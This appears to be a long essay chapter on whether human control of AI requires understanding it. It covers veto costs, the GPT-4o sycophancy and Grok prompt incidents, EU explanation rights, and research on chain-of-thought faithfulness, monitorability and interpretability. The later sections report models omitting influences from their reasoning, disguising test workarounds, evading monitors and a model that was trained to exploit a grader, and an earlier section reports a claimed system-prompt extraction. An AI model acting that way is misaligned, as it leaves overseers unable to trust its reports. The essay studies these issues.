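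Improving the model makes the clerk's job harder. If only one decision in a hundred is wrong, she must be more than 99 times as likely to stop a wrong decision as a right one. Bainbridge observed that people lose their attention and skill when failures are rare, so h probably falls as the required ratio rises. Wiener's delay also raises the required ratio. If half the money has gone by the time the clerk stops a bad payment, L is half as large, and the ratio she needs in the first example rises from 9 to 18.

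The best reply for the control view is that the two kinds of mistake often cause losses of different sizes. If one decision in ten is wrong and L is more than nine times C, even stopping decisions at random prevents more loss than it causes. Suppose L is 20 times C. The clerk who stops every fifth decision at random now prevents losses worth 400 C and causes losses worth 180 C. The stop is worth having even though nobody in this example understands anything about the model. Someone who suspects that an AI agent is about to delete a company's records should therefore stop it first and investigate later, if restarting it takes only a few minutes.

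But if stopping a fifth of the decisions at random gains 220 C, stopping all of them gains 1,100 C. So when stopping decisions at random helps, the best blind policy is to leave the system off. The reply therefore supports keeping an off switch and using it when a system is too dangerous to run. To keep the system running and stop it only when necessary, the clerk needs some way to tell good decisions from bad ones.

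A person may not need to understand a model to veto its outputs usefully. The nurse described by Kieseberg and colleagues can reject every diagnosis of testicular cancer in a woman without ever rejecting a correct diagnosis. The share of wrong diagnoses she rejects, h, may be small, because most are less absurd than that, but the share of correct ones she rejects, f, is zero, so her veto always helps. A list of the kinds of applicants for whom the model has often failed could help the clerk in a similar way. Understanding the model is one way to raise h relative to f, but other ways take less effort.

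Stopping can also be the worse mistake. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back a safeguard that was working, and the damage was enormous. In such cases C may be larger than L, and an overseer who stops things whenever she is unsure will do a lot of harm. An organisation gradually moves toward this situation as it comes to depend on its AI system, because each interruption becomes more disruptive.

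The calculation leaves out the cost of the clerk's time and any value people place on having a human involved. It also adds up losses without accounting for who suffers them. A needless refusal may lose the bank a little profit and the applicant her house, so they could disagree about whether the same veto is worth having.

### What would settle the question

Both sides can accept that a person needs timely information to use a stop control well. Advocates of understanding still have to show that knowing how the system reaches its decisions helps people stop more of its errors than a good set of outside checks does, without leading to more needless stops.

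Researchers could test this by giving three groups of overseers the same power to stop a system. The first would see only its outputs. The second would also see its past record for each kind of case and get automatic warnings about implausible results. The third would have all of that, plus an account of the system's reasoning that researchers had checked against its internal workings. The researchers would plant errors in the system's decisions so that they knew which stops were right, and measure h, f and the time each person took.

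In such an experiment, errors would have to be rare and people would have to work full shifts for weeks, or the experiment would miss the boredom that Bainbridge describes. Some errors should be of kinds that the past record doesn't contain and the automatic warnings don't cover, because understanding ought to help most with these. The researchers should also include tasks where stopping is very disruptive, since stopping without understanding works too well when it causes little disruption.

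A bank would find it harder to measure these things in ordinary business, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of them. If the third group caught many more of the unfamiliar errors than the second, at the same rate of needless stops, it would be hard to keep claiming that people can control that system without understanding it. If the second group did just as well, the bank could spend its money on better records and warnings, and it would need a reason other than control to explain the model to its overseers.

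## Who holds the controls and who is owed an explanation

An overseer at the bank may need an explanation of the model's reasoning to catch its mistakes. Other people may also have a claim to one, such as the applicant, who can't stop the model and is the one who loses the loan. The term "human-controlled" doesn't specify which human controls the system, and it usually isn't the user.

In the bank example, the user and the affected person are different people, but one person can be both, as Cheon (2025) points out in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*. Someone who picks a film from a list of recommendations or asks a chatbot for advice fills both roles. But the chatbot user still doesn't decide which version she gets or what its maker has told it to do. Two incidents in the spring of 2025 show how much that can matter.

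### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Only OpenAI could withdraw the update. Users could write custom instructions about how ChatGPT should answer them, which is "instruction" in Critch and Krueger's sense. They could also rate replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI had added these ratings to the reward signals used in training, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Users had therefore helped to cause the fault without choosing it.

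Users could see the replies and little else. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it, and later admitted that its release notes had too little information. It also hid the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot before a conversation starts. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its prompt, and to have compared it with the prompt OpenAI used after the withdrawal. Anyone else who wanted to know what instructions OpenAI had given the model had to rely on his claim.

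Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. VentureBeat (2025) describes the widespread reports that followed, including some that ChatGPT was supporting delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

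The episode supports the control view in one respect, because users got a better model without having to understand anything. OpenAI withdrew the update before it had worked out the cause, and its explanation on 2 May was still tentative. But the withdrawal did not help someone who had already acted on the model's advice that Saturday, perhaps by sending an angry resignation letter. She would have a particular reason to reconsider only if she learned that the advice came from a faulty version.

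Critics also objected to the model's behavior without knowing its cause. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune that the model clearly had different goals from the ones OpenAI wanted for it. He needed only the Model Spec and the model's replies to make this complaint.

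OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised users a choice of default personalities and said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback". These measures would give users more information and more ways to instruct the model, but OpenAI would still decide when to release or withdraw a version.

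### The change to Grok's prompt

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers questions on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, which largely lack evidence, in unrelated conversations. In one example from VentureBeat, a user had asked why business software is hard to replace.

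People noticed the change because Grok's replies were so far off topic. If the new instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, many users might have mistaken the result for Grok's usual answer.

By 16 May, xAI had published an explanation. It said the change was unauthorised, violated company policy and had bypassed the usual review. It promised additional checks and a round-the-clock monitoring team. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. VentureBeat points out that xAI gave no names and no technical detail about what had changed. By the company's own account, xAI did not fully control Grok, since one person could alter what it told the public without permission.

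In a similar incident three months earlier, an employee had instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, according to Fortune (2025). xAI let users read Grok's prompts, and several found the instruction and posted about it. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. Because users could read the prompt, they could identify the exact instruction they objected to, rather than only report that Grok was behaving oddly, but they still needed xAI to remove it.

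Publishing prompts helps only if the published version is the one in use. In July 2025, xAI blamed another incident, in which Grok produced antisemitic replies, partly on a line in the prompt about not being afraid to offend politically correct people. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this line did not appear in the history of the published prompts. He suggested that xAI update the public copy automatically instead of by hand.

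A prompt is only one influence on a chatbot's behavior. The Decoder noted that xAI had disclosed little about how it trained Grok. OpenAI said the fault in GPT-4o came from training, so publishing the prompt might not have revealed it.

Most companies disclose even less. Of the eight developers covered in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only Anthropic and xAI had published prompts for their leading systems by November 2025, and Anthropic's left out the descriptions of the tools its model can use. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, so the regulator can read instructions that are withheld from users.

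In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) distinguishes whether outsiders can understand the reasons for an American government agency's decision from whether they can identify who is responsible for it. This distinction is useful for comparing the two companies' accounts. OpenAI accepted responsibility for launching the update but could only partly explain why the model had changed. xAI could trace the cause to a single instruction, but the public never learned who had written it or why.

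### What European law gives to whom

European law treats oversight and explanation as separate duties, owed to different people. The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness.

Article 14 of the Act, which covers control, requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it. Article 13 requires the supplier to give the organisation using the system, such as the bank, enough information to interpret its outputs and use it properly. Both articles therefore require some understanding by the bank and its staff, but not by the applicant.

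The applicant's right is in Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system of a listed kind and the decision affects someone's legal position, or affects her in a similarly significant way. If she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. (Systems that run critical infrastructure are excluded.)

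The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives her a further right when a machine makes the decision alone. For a privately owned credit-scoring model that the Act classes as high-risk, the provisions compare as follows:

| Provision | Who benefits | What they can expect | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The bank | Information for interpreting and using the model | 2 December 2027 |
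| AI Act, Article 14 | The bank's overseers | The means to understand the model's limits, override it and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The applicant | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| GDPR, Article 15 | An applicant whom a machine assessed alone | Meaningful information about the logic involved | 25 May 2018 |

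The AI Omnibus, an EU regulation, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules on high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). These sections will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

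Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes, and the Omnibus neither postpones nor amends it. It has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026. It may have little practical effect for some time, because the right covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. Until those rules apply, a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

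Systems already in use pose a second difficulty. Under Article 111, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) describes this as an exemption from "the high-risk obligations", which might or might not include explaining decisions, but the article itself refers to the whole regulation. Read literally, it would let a bank introduce its model in 2026, leave the design unchanged, and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

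The Omnibus also changed what other people can expect to know. Companies must still take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough. The AI Office has gained the power to order companies under its supervision to give it access to their AI systems and explain them.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on the GDPR right in February 2025 (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, and the court ruled on what she was entitled to know.

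The court held that she could demand a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied in using her data to reach the result. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not follow them. Michie and Johnston had objected to full printouts of a program's working for the same reason. The court suggested that Dun & Bradstreet could instead tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

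Suppose the bank wrote to the applicant that her recorded debts of €9,000 had counted most against her, and that with debts of €6,000 she would have got the loan. She could check the figure, correct it if it was wrong, and otherwise know what to change before she applied again. The letter helps her only if it is true, and the words "actually applied" suggest that a merely plausible explanation would not satisfy the court. Whether the bank can find out what the model did is a separate problem.

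The rule covers only decisions that a machine makes alone, but the court applies it more broadly than that wording suggests. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank's decisions would therefore still fall under the rule if a clerk merely passed the scores on.

### Why people might be owed reasons

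None of these laws explains why the applicant should be owed reasons. "The Right to Explanation", a paper by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, argues that people need them because they spend much of their lives subject to the decisions of employers, lenders and government offices. This gives them an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their own interests to such institutions. They need to know the rules beforehand to plan, and the reasons afterwards to challenge mistakes. An institution that can't tell people how it decides deprives them of both.

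On this view, the applicant has a claim to an explanation even if the bank's model is more accurate than any loan officer. An account of the bank's rules and how they applied to her would help her plan her finances or show that the model has her confused with someone else, which the model's accuracy doesn't do.

Seth Lazar reaches a similar conclusion by a different route in "Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation". He starts from the idea that anyone who exercises power over others must do so legitimately and with proper authority. Reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to tell that this is the case, and they can't if the powerful are unable to explain their decisions and the computer systems behind them.

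Lazar thinks an explanation is owed to the community, whereas Vredenburgh is mainly concerned with the person facing a decision. In the Grok case, nobody was refused anything, so there was no individual decision to explain. But xAI can influence what a great many people read about politics, so even people who have never used Grok have a reason to care who writes its instructions. A bank might publish its prompt, which serves that public interest, without explaining a decision to the applicant, or do the reverse. The AI Act's register of high-risk systems is a modest step toward informing the public. Suppliers must enter in it a basic description of the data a system uses and its operating logic, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

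Both arguments depend on how much power the institution has. A ChatGPT user who dislikes being flattered can switch to another chatbot, so OpenAI seems to have less power over her than an employer has over its staff. An applicant can try another bank, unless every bank buys its scores from the same company. The argument is also stronger when people can't tell that they have a reason to leave, as might have happened with a subtler change to Grok.

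Lazar's requirement may also demand less of companies than it first appears. If regulators, journalists and independent experts could examine the bank's model and report their findings, the community might be able to judge whether the bank was using its power properly. The applicant would still not know why she was refused, and her claim to that information has to rest on something like Vredenburgh's argument.

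### Trade secrets, gaming and cost

One reason companies have given for objecting to explanations is trade secrecy. Dun & Bradstreet made this argument, and a company that sells credit scores has an obvious interest in hiding its formula. The Court of Justice did not dismiss the concern, but it refused to let the company decide the matter itself. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A country may not automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved.

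This seems a reasonable compromise, partly because the applicant doesn't need the formula. Telling her that her debts counted against her reveals little that a competing lender couldn't guess. The compromise is less clearly reasonable when thousands of people get such letters, because a competitor who collected enough of them could begin to reconstruct the model, just as refused applicants could pool theirs to expose a rule about postcodes.

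The same letters could help people game the model, which was the lender's worry in Tomsett and colleagues' example. But not everything that raises a score is gaming. If the applicant pays off part of her debt, she becomes a safer borrower and the bank gains as well. Gaming becomes possible when the model relies on something people can change without becoming more likely to repay. For example, if it gives higher scores to people who apply from an expensive phone, applicants who know this can borrow one. The bank would then lose a useful signal, although an applicant with a cheap phone might fairly ask why it was judging her by that.

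Secrecy is easier to justify in fraud detection, because a detailed explanation could teach criminals how to avoid being caught. Even then, the bank could tell an honest customer that it blocked her payment because it suspected fraud, and give her a way to prove who she is.

Explanations also cost money, take time and sometimes reduce accuracy. Cheon argues that making algorithms explicable is a duty that other duties can outweigh. His examples include the need for accuracy in medical diagnosis and for speed in an emergency service. Explaining a hiring decision in full could also expose an applicant's private information. But he adds that such a trade-off is legitimate only if the people affected accept it, and the bank can hardly assume that the people it refuses will.

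Caputo uses an American air quality rule to show how burdensome explaining can become. The government took three years to change one number, its limit on fine particles. Officials processed 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page preamble to what was supposed to be a concise statement. Caputo calls this kind of burden a "scrutability tax". He hopes audits can reduce it, because one evaluation of an AI system can support many later decisions. But like any other test record, an audit can't show the applicant whether the model got her own case right.

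A letter explaining the decision to each refused applicant costs far less than rewriting a national air standard. Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 people a year and spends €2 on each letter. If one in ten of them objects, and a clerk spends €30 worth of time on each objection, the total cost is €20,000 + €30,000 = €50,000. If 5 per cent of the refusals were wrong, and the letters lead to one in five of those being corrected, the bank corrects 100 decisions at €500 each. The letters are worth their cost if a wrong refusal does more than €500 of harm.

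These numbers are invented, but the problem is real. The bank pays the €500 while the applicant gets most of the benefit, so a bank that considers only its profits may send too few explanations, even when they do more good than harm. This is one argument for making explanations a legal right. The example also leaves out the benefit Vredenburgh cares about most, which is that an applicant who learns the refusal was correct can still use the explanation to plan.

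### Grounds to contest and power to change

An explanation gives the applicant grounds to contest a decision, and control lets the bank change it, but neither guarantees that the bank will reconsider. Article 86 entitles her to an explanation but doesn't oblige anyone to review the decision. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override the model, but not that they listen to her.

The GDPR fills this gap for decisions that a machine makes alone. When a company relies on a contract or the person's consent to make such decisions, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give her side and to contest the result. But if the bank has a clerk review each score and make up his own mind, the decision is no longer fully automated, and she loses the right to contest it under this rule. More human control at the bank could therefore leave the applicant with fewer rights against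 it.

For ordinary consumer loans, another EU law, the 2023 directive on consumer credit, largely removes the problem. From 20 November 2026, someone whose credit assessment involved automated processing can ask the bank for a clear explanation, give her own view, and request a review of the decision. She has these rights whether or not a clerk took part. The directive doesn't cover job applicants. If a recruiter uses an AI ranking but makes the final choice himself, Article 86 may eventually entitle an applicant to learn what part the ranking played. To get the decision changed, she would have to persuade the employer or find a ground for a legal claim, such as discrimination, and the explanation might be her first evidence for that claim.

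## Whether an AI system's explanations match its reasoning

A rejected job applicant who uses an AI system's explanation as evidence of discrimination needs it to describe what the system actually did. So does a loan applicant who plans to spend a year paying down her debts because the bank cited them when it rejected her. The four main ways to get an explanation are to ask the system for its reasons after it answers, read the reasoning it wrote before answering, examine its internal computations, or design it to work from hypotheses that it has to state. Each can produce false explanations in a different way.

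### Reasons given after the answer

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads each application and writes "approve" or "refuse". The clerk asks why the model refused an applicant, and it writes that her debts are too high. A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. When the model writes its reason, that text already includes the refusal. A plausible reason for refusing her is a natural continuation, whether or not her debts affected the decision.

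Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, expect the explanations LLMs generate to resemble human ones, because models learn from so many human explanations. People usually mention only one or two causes. They also add illustrations. For example, someone might explain that 12 divided by 4 is 3 because four people who share a 12-slice pizza get three slices each. That helps the listener, but it may not be how the speaker worked out the answer.

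Kunz and Kuhlmann had three people rate answers that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave to 200 instructions. At least two raters found an explanation in 137 of the answers. Of these explanations, 79 picked out contributing factors and 86 contained illustrations. No two raters agreed that any given explanation was misleading. But the raters had only the text, so they could judge whether an explanation argued for a wrong answer but not whether GPT-4 had used the reasons it gave.

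To check whether an AI system's explanation matches its reasoning, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer. They can ask a model the same question with and without an irrelevant cue, such as a remark that the user favours one of the options. If the cue changes the answer but the explanation doesn't mention the cue, the explanation has left out a cause.

### Reasoning written before the answer

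A chain of thought seems more likely to be faithful, because the model writes it before the answer and can use it to reach that answer. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations made the case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* for reading chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. They call a chain of thought monitorable if a reader, usually another AI model, can use it to detect what the model is doing.

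Their argument rests on how most current language models work. For each piece of text it produces, the model passes information through a stack of layers in one direction. Results from later layers can reach earlier ones only if the model writes something down and reads it back. A long calculation therefore has to pass through the written text at some point, as a person doing long division has to write down the intermediate results. Because models learn from human writing, they tend to use words in the ordinary way, though in principle the text could be unreadable to people.

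Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to write out its reasoning from a mere tendency to do so. A model often writes down reasoning when it doesn't need to, and monitors can benefit from that too, but the model could stop doing so. In the loan applicant's case, the bank's model might have to write out its working to reconcile twelve months of bank statements. But marking her down for her postcode takes a single step, so the model could do it without writing anything about postcodes.

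In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to questions and had models reason step by step before answering. The cues affected the answers but, according to Kunz and Kuhlmann, never appeared in the explanations. Those models reasoned in text only because they were prompted to. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, usually rewarding them for the final answer rather than for how the reasoning looks. Chen and colleagues (2025) examined these newer models and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

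Korbak and colleagues cite both studies and accept that chains of thought are incomplete. But they point out that tests of faithfulness have typically used simple questions, which a model may answer without any written reasoning. Omissions on such questions show that models don't reliably write out their reasoning when they don't need to. They are weaker evidence about difficult tasks, where the model has to write its reasoning down.

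### Legibility and coverage

Emmons and colleagues, whose legibility scores appeared earlier, studied difficult tasks and doubted that anyone could measure faithfulness directly, since that would require comparing the text with a full account of the model's internal process. So they added a second measure, coverage, which is the extent to which the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A reader with the same expertise as the person who asked should be able to follow the text without adding any substantial step.

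Scores for legibility and coverage can differ widely. In one example, a model answers an English question about a right triangle with complete reasoning in German. That gets 0 out of 4 for legibility and 4 for coverage. If the model instead uses English but writes only that it must compute the square root of 25, it gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage, because it skipped the steps that lead to 25.

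To check the language model that did the grading, Emmons and colleagues took good chains of thought and damaged them on purpose. Removing important steps lowered the coverage score and often left legibility intact, as it should. The five models they graded scored nearly as well on coverage as on legibility (both as percentages of the maximum):

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
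| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

Qwen3 sometimes seemed to guess at a crucial step and hide that it had guessed. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes argued for one solution and then gave another without justifying the change.

High coverage means that the text contains a way to reach the answer, but the model might have reached it differently. For example, a model that had memorised the answer to a famous problem could still write out a perfect derivation. Emmons and colleagues tried to avoid such cases by choosing problems that the models could probably not solve without writing. Their results are encouraging for hard mathematics and science questions in 2025, but the bank can learn little from them about quick judgements on loan applications.

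### Why monitorability may not last

Korbak and colleagues call monitorability "fragile" because it depends on how developers happen to train and build models. They describe four ways to lose it:

- **More training on results.** If developers reward a model only for right answers, and do so on a much larger scale, its written reasoning may drift away from ordinary language.
- **Training the reasoning directly.** Developers may reward chains of thought for being short, polite or harmless-looking. The text may then improve in those respects and reflect the model's decisions less well.
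- **Indirect pressure.** The same internal numbers produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answer to please people can also change the reasoning.
- **New designs.** A model that can do long calculations internally doesn't need to write them down.

OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) that the chain of thought of its newest model, Astra, is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models.

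In OpenAI's tests, Astra performed a task and a second model tried to answer a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, which resembled the cue experiments, OpenAI added something to the task, such as a hint, and checked whether the second model could tell that the addition had influenced Astra's answer. In others, the second model had to identify the steps Astra had taken, or judge from Astra's reasoning whether it had cheated on a coding task.

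Most of the decline came from Astra's chains of thought being shorter than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often empty or nearly empty. In three sets of tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, but it remained in two others. In those two, the added influence shifted Astra's answers, while its chain of thought contained a reason that seemed independent of that influence. Turpin and colleagues had found the same fault in much weaker models three years earlier.

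Astra was also vaguer than Sol about some of its shortcuts. In coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described such workarounds as ordinary tidying of the code. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but Astra sometimes succeeded in avoiding detection when OpenAI instructed it to.

On one set of health questions, however, Astra's chain of thought revealed less about an added influence than Sol's did, but its final answers acknowledged that influence more often. The explanation in a final answer can therefore be more informative than the reasoning before it, which is another reason to test explanations case by case rather than assume that the chain of thought is more accurate.

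The most worrying finding for the argument from necessity is that Astra could still do many more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI stopped it from reasoning in text. Evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, suggest that the length of task it can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer this mode to customers, but as models need less written reasoning, they can do more that doesn't appear in it.

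OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its other tests suggested that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. Both findings can be true, since a model can misbehave less often and also reveal less when it does. But the decline makes it harder to check that Astra behaves well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the company needs ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. OpenAI was testing its own product, though it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the decline.

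Some experts blame, or at least fear, a change in Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses "looped Transformers", which send information through the same layers several times, allowing more reasoning before the model writes anything. The safety experts it quotes worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry standard. OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra got better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, but it is fairly sure that the model's design is not the reason.

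### Reading a model's internal computations

A model's explanation may leave out parts of its reasoning, but researchers can look at the computations that produce the explanation. Each layer of a language model represents what the model is working on as a long list of numbers. Interpretability tools are designed to translate some of these numbers into something people can understand. The translation can be wrong or incomplete, even though the numbers are a perfect record of what the layer computed.

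Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of this activity that a model is able to put into words. They studied Anthropic's Claude models with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. Let h be the numbers in one layer and h_final the numbers in the last layer, from which the model chooses its next word. The researchers measured how a small change in h alters h_final, at that point in the text and later, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

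J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

They could then take the numbers from any single moment and work out which words those numbers make the model more likely to say:

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W turns them into a score for each word in the model's vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to one. The highest-scoring words are those the model is primed to output, even if it never outputs them. Averaging over many texts picks out what a pattern of activity generally primes the model to output, rather than its effect in one sentence.

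Given the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced only the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. This is much better evidence than finding "spider" in the lens output, because it shows that the model was using the unstated step. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

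These reportable patterns never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the activity of any layer of the model. According to Anthropic, when researchers blocked them, Claude still held normal conversations but lost its more advanced abilities.

Much of what a model does bypasses the part its explanations draw on, so an explanation may not match the process that produced the behavior. In one experiment, researchers swapped Claude's internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read Spanish passages. It said the passages were in French when asked, but still continued them in fluent Spanish. In another experiment, Claude read text with lines of a certain length, and the researchers changed its internal character count from the forties to the sixties. It then reported a line length of 65 characters instead of 46, but still broke lines in the right place when it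 continued the text.

The information a model uses to describe something can differ from the information that governs its behaviour, so a model could report everything available to it and still be wrong about why it acted. If a model making loan decisions handled postcodes the way Claude handles line breaks, asking it about postcodes might reveal nothing useful, though Gurnee and colleagues did not study loan decisions.

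The lens can also miss concepts. It finds only those that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. In a test of whether one swap would carry over to several kinds of question, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Swaps of small numbers often failed. Claude may handle small numbers outside the reportable part, or the lens may be reading the wrong place for them. An auditor who found no sign of "postcode" would face the same uncertainty.

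The lens's findings can be alarming. Gurnee and colleagues used it on two models trained to misbehave. It showed "secretly" and "trick" in one that wrote malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in one that exploited an automated grader's biases. In some safety tests it showed "fake", and when the researchers removed that pattern, the model showed harmful tendencies it had not displayed before. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explainer, reproduces a small example of the method on an openly available model, which is encouraging but much less than a full replication.

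### A system built around hypotheses

The remaining approach is to design a system whose answers come from explicit theories. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose one called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They think it is dangerous to build very capable AI agents, which act in the world to achieve goals, before anyone knows how to make those goals safe. Scientist AI would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals.

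It has two parts. The *world model* takes in observations and proposes theories about what caused them, written as statements that people can read. It keeps many competing theories and gives each a probability. A theory gets a high probability if it is short and fits the observations well. The *inference machine* takes a question and estimates the probability of a possible answer by averaging over the theories. If D stands for the observations, T for a theory, X for the question and Y for the answer, the two steps are

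P(T | D) ∝ P(T) × P(D | T)

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T), summed over all theories T.

Suppose a loan applicant missed two payments last year. One theory is that she lost her job and has since found another, and a second is that she habitually spends more than she earns. With invented numbers, the world model might assign these theories probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If she would repay with a probability of 0.9 under the first theory and 0.4 under the second, the inference machine should calculate her probability of repaying as 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. The clerk could read both theories and ask for a payslip to test one of them. Michie and Johnston wanted reasons that people could refute in this way.

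Bengio and colleagues argue that Scientist AI would be trustworthy because it would have no goals. A system with goals may deceive people if deception helps achieve them. Scientist AI's training would reward only accurate probabilities, and each question would have one correct probability given the observations and the assumptions, so choosing an answer for its effect on the reader would not increase the reward. The system would also keep no memory from one question to the next, so it could not carry out a plan over time. Users could ask it to predict what would happen if nobody saw its prediction, which would remove the incentive to make forecasts that come true because people believe them.

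The design also addresses the tendency of models that imitate human writing to repeat some of its false claims. Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote that X" as an observation, and X as one possible cause of it, along with the writer's motives and mistakes. It could then estimate whether X is true instead of whether people tend to say it.

One of the theories could still contain a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely because a theory with a hidden goal takes longer to state, and each extra bit of length halves its starting probability. Ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less likely. They accept that goals might emerge in ways they haven't foreseen, and that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next and feeding back the results.

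Even if the argument about goals shows that the system would have no motive to deceive, the system could still be wrong. No computer can average over every possible theory, so the inference machine would be a neural network that approximates the average. It might miss a good theory or give a known one the wrong weight. Bengio and colleagues want the system to report how uncertain its estimates are, and they expect the errors to shrink with more computing power.

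The approximation also brings back the problem the design was meant to solve. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network's direct answer to a particular question "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compare the network to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges by intuition how a stream will move. A user could ask for a justification, then for a justification of any part of it, and so on. The system would favour justifications whose statements fit together and make its prediction more certain. These should be good arguments, but they may not describe how the network reached its answer.

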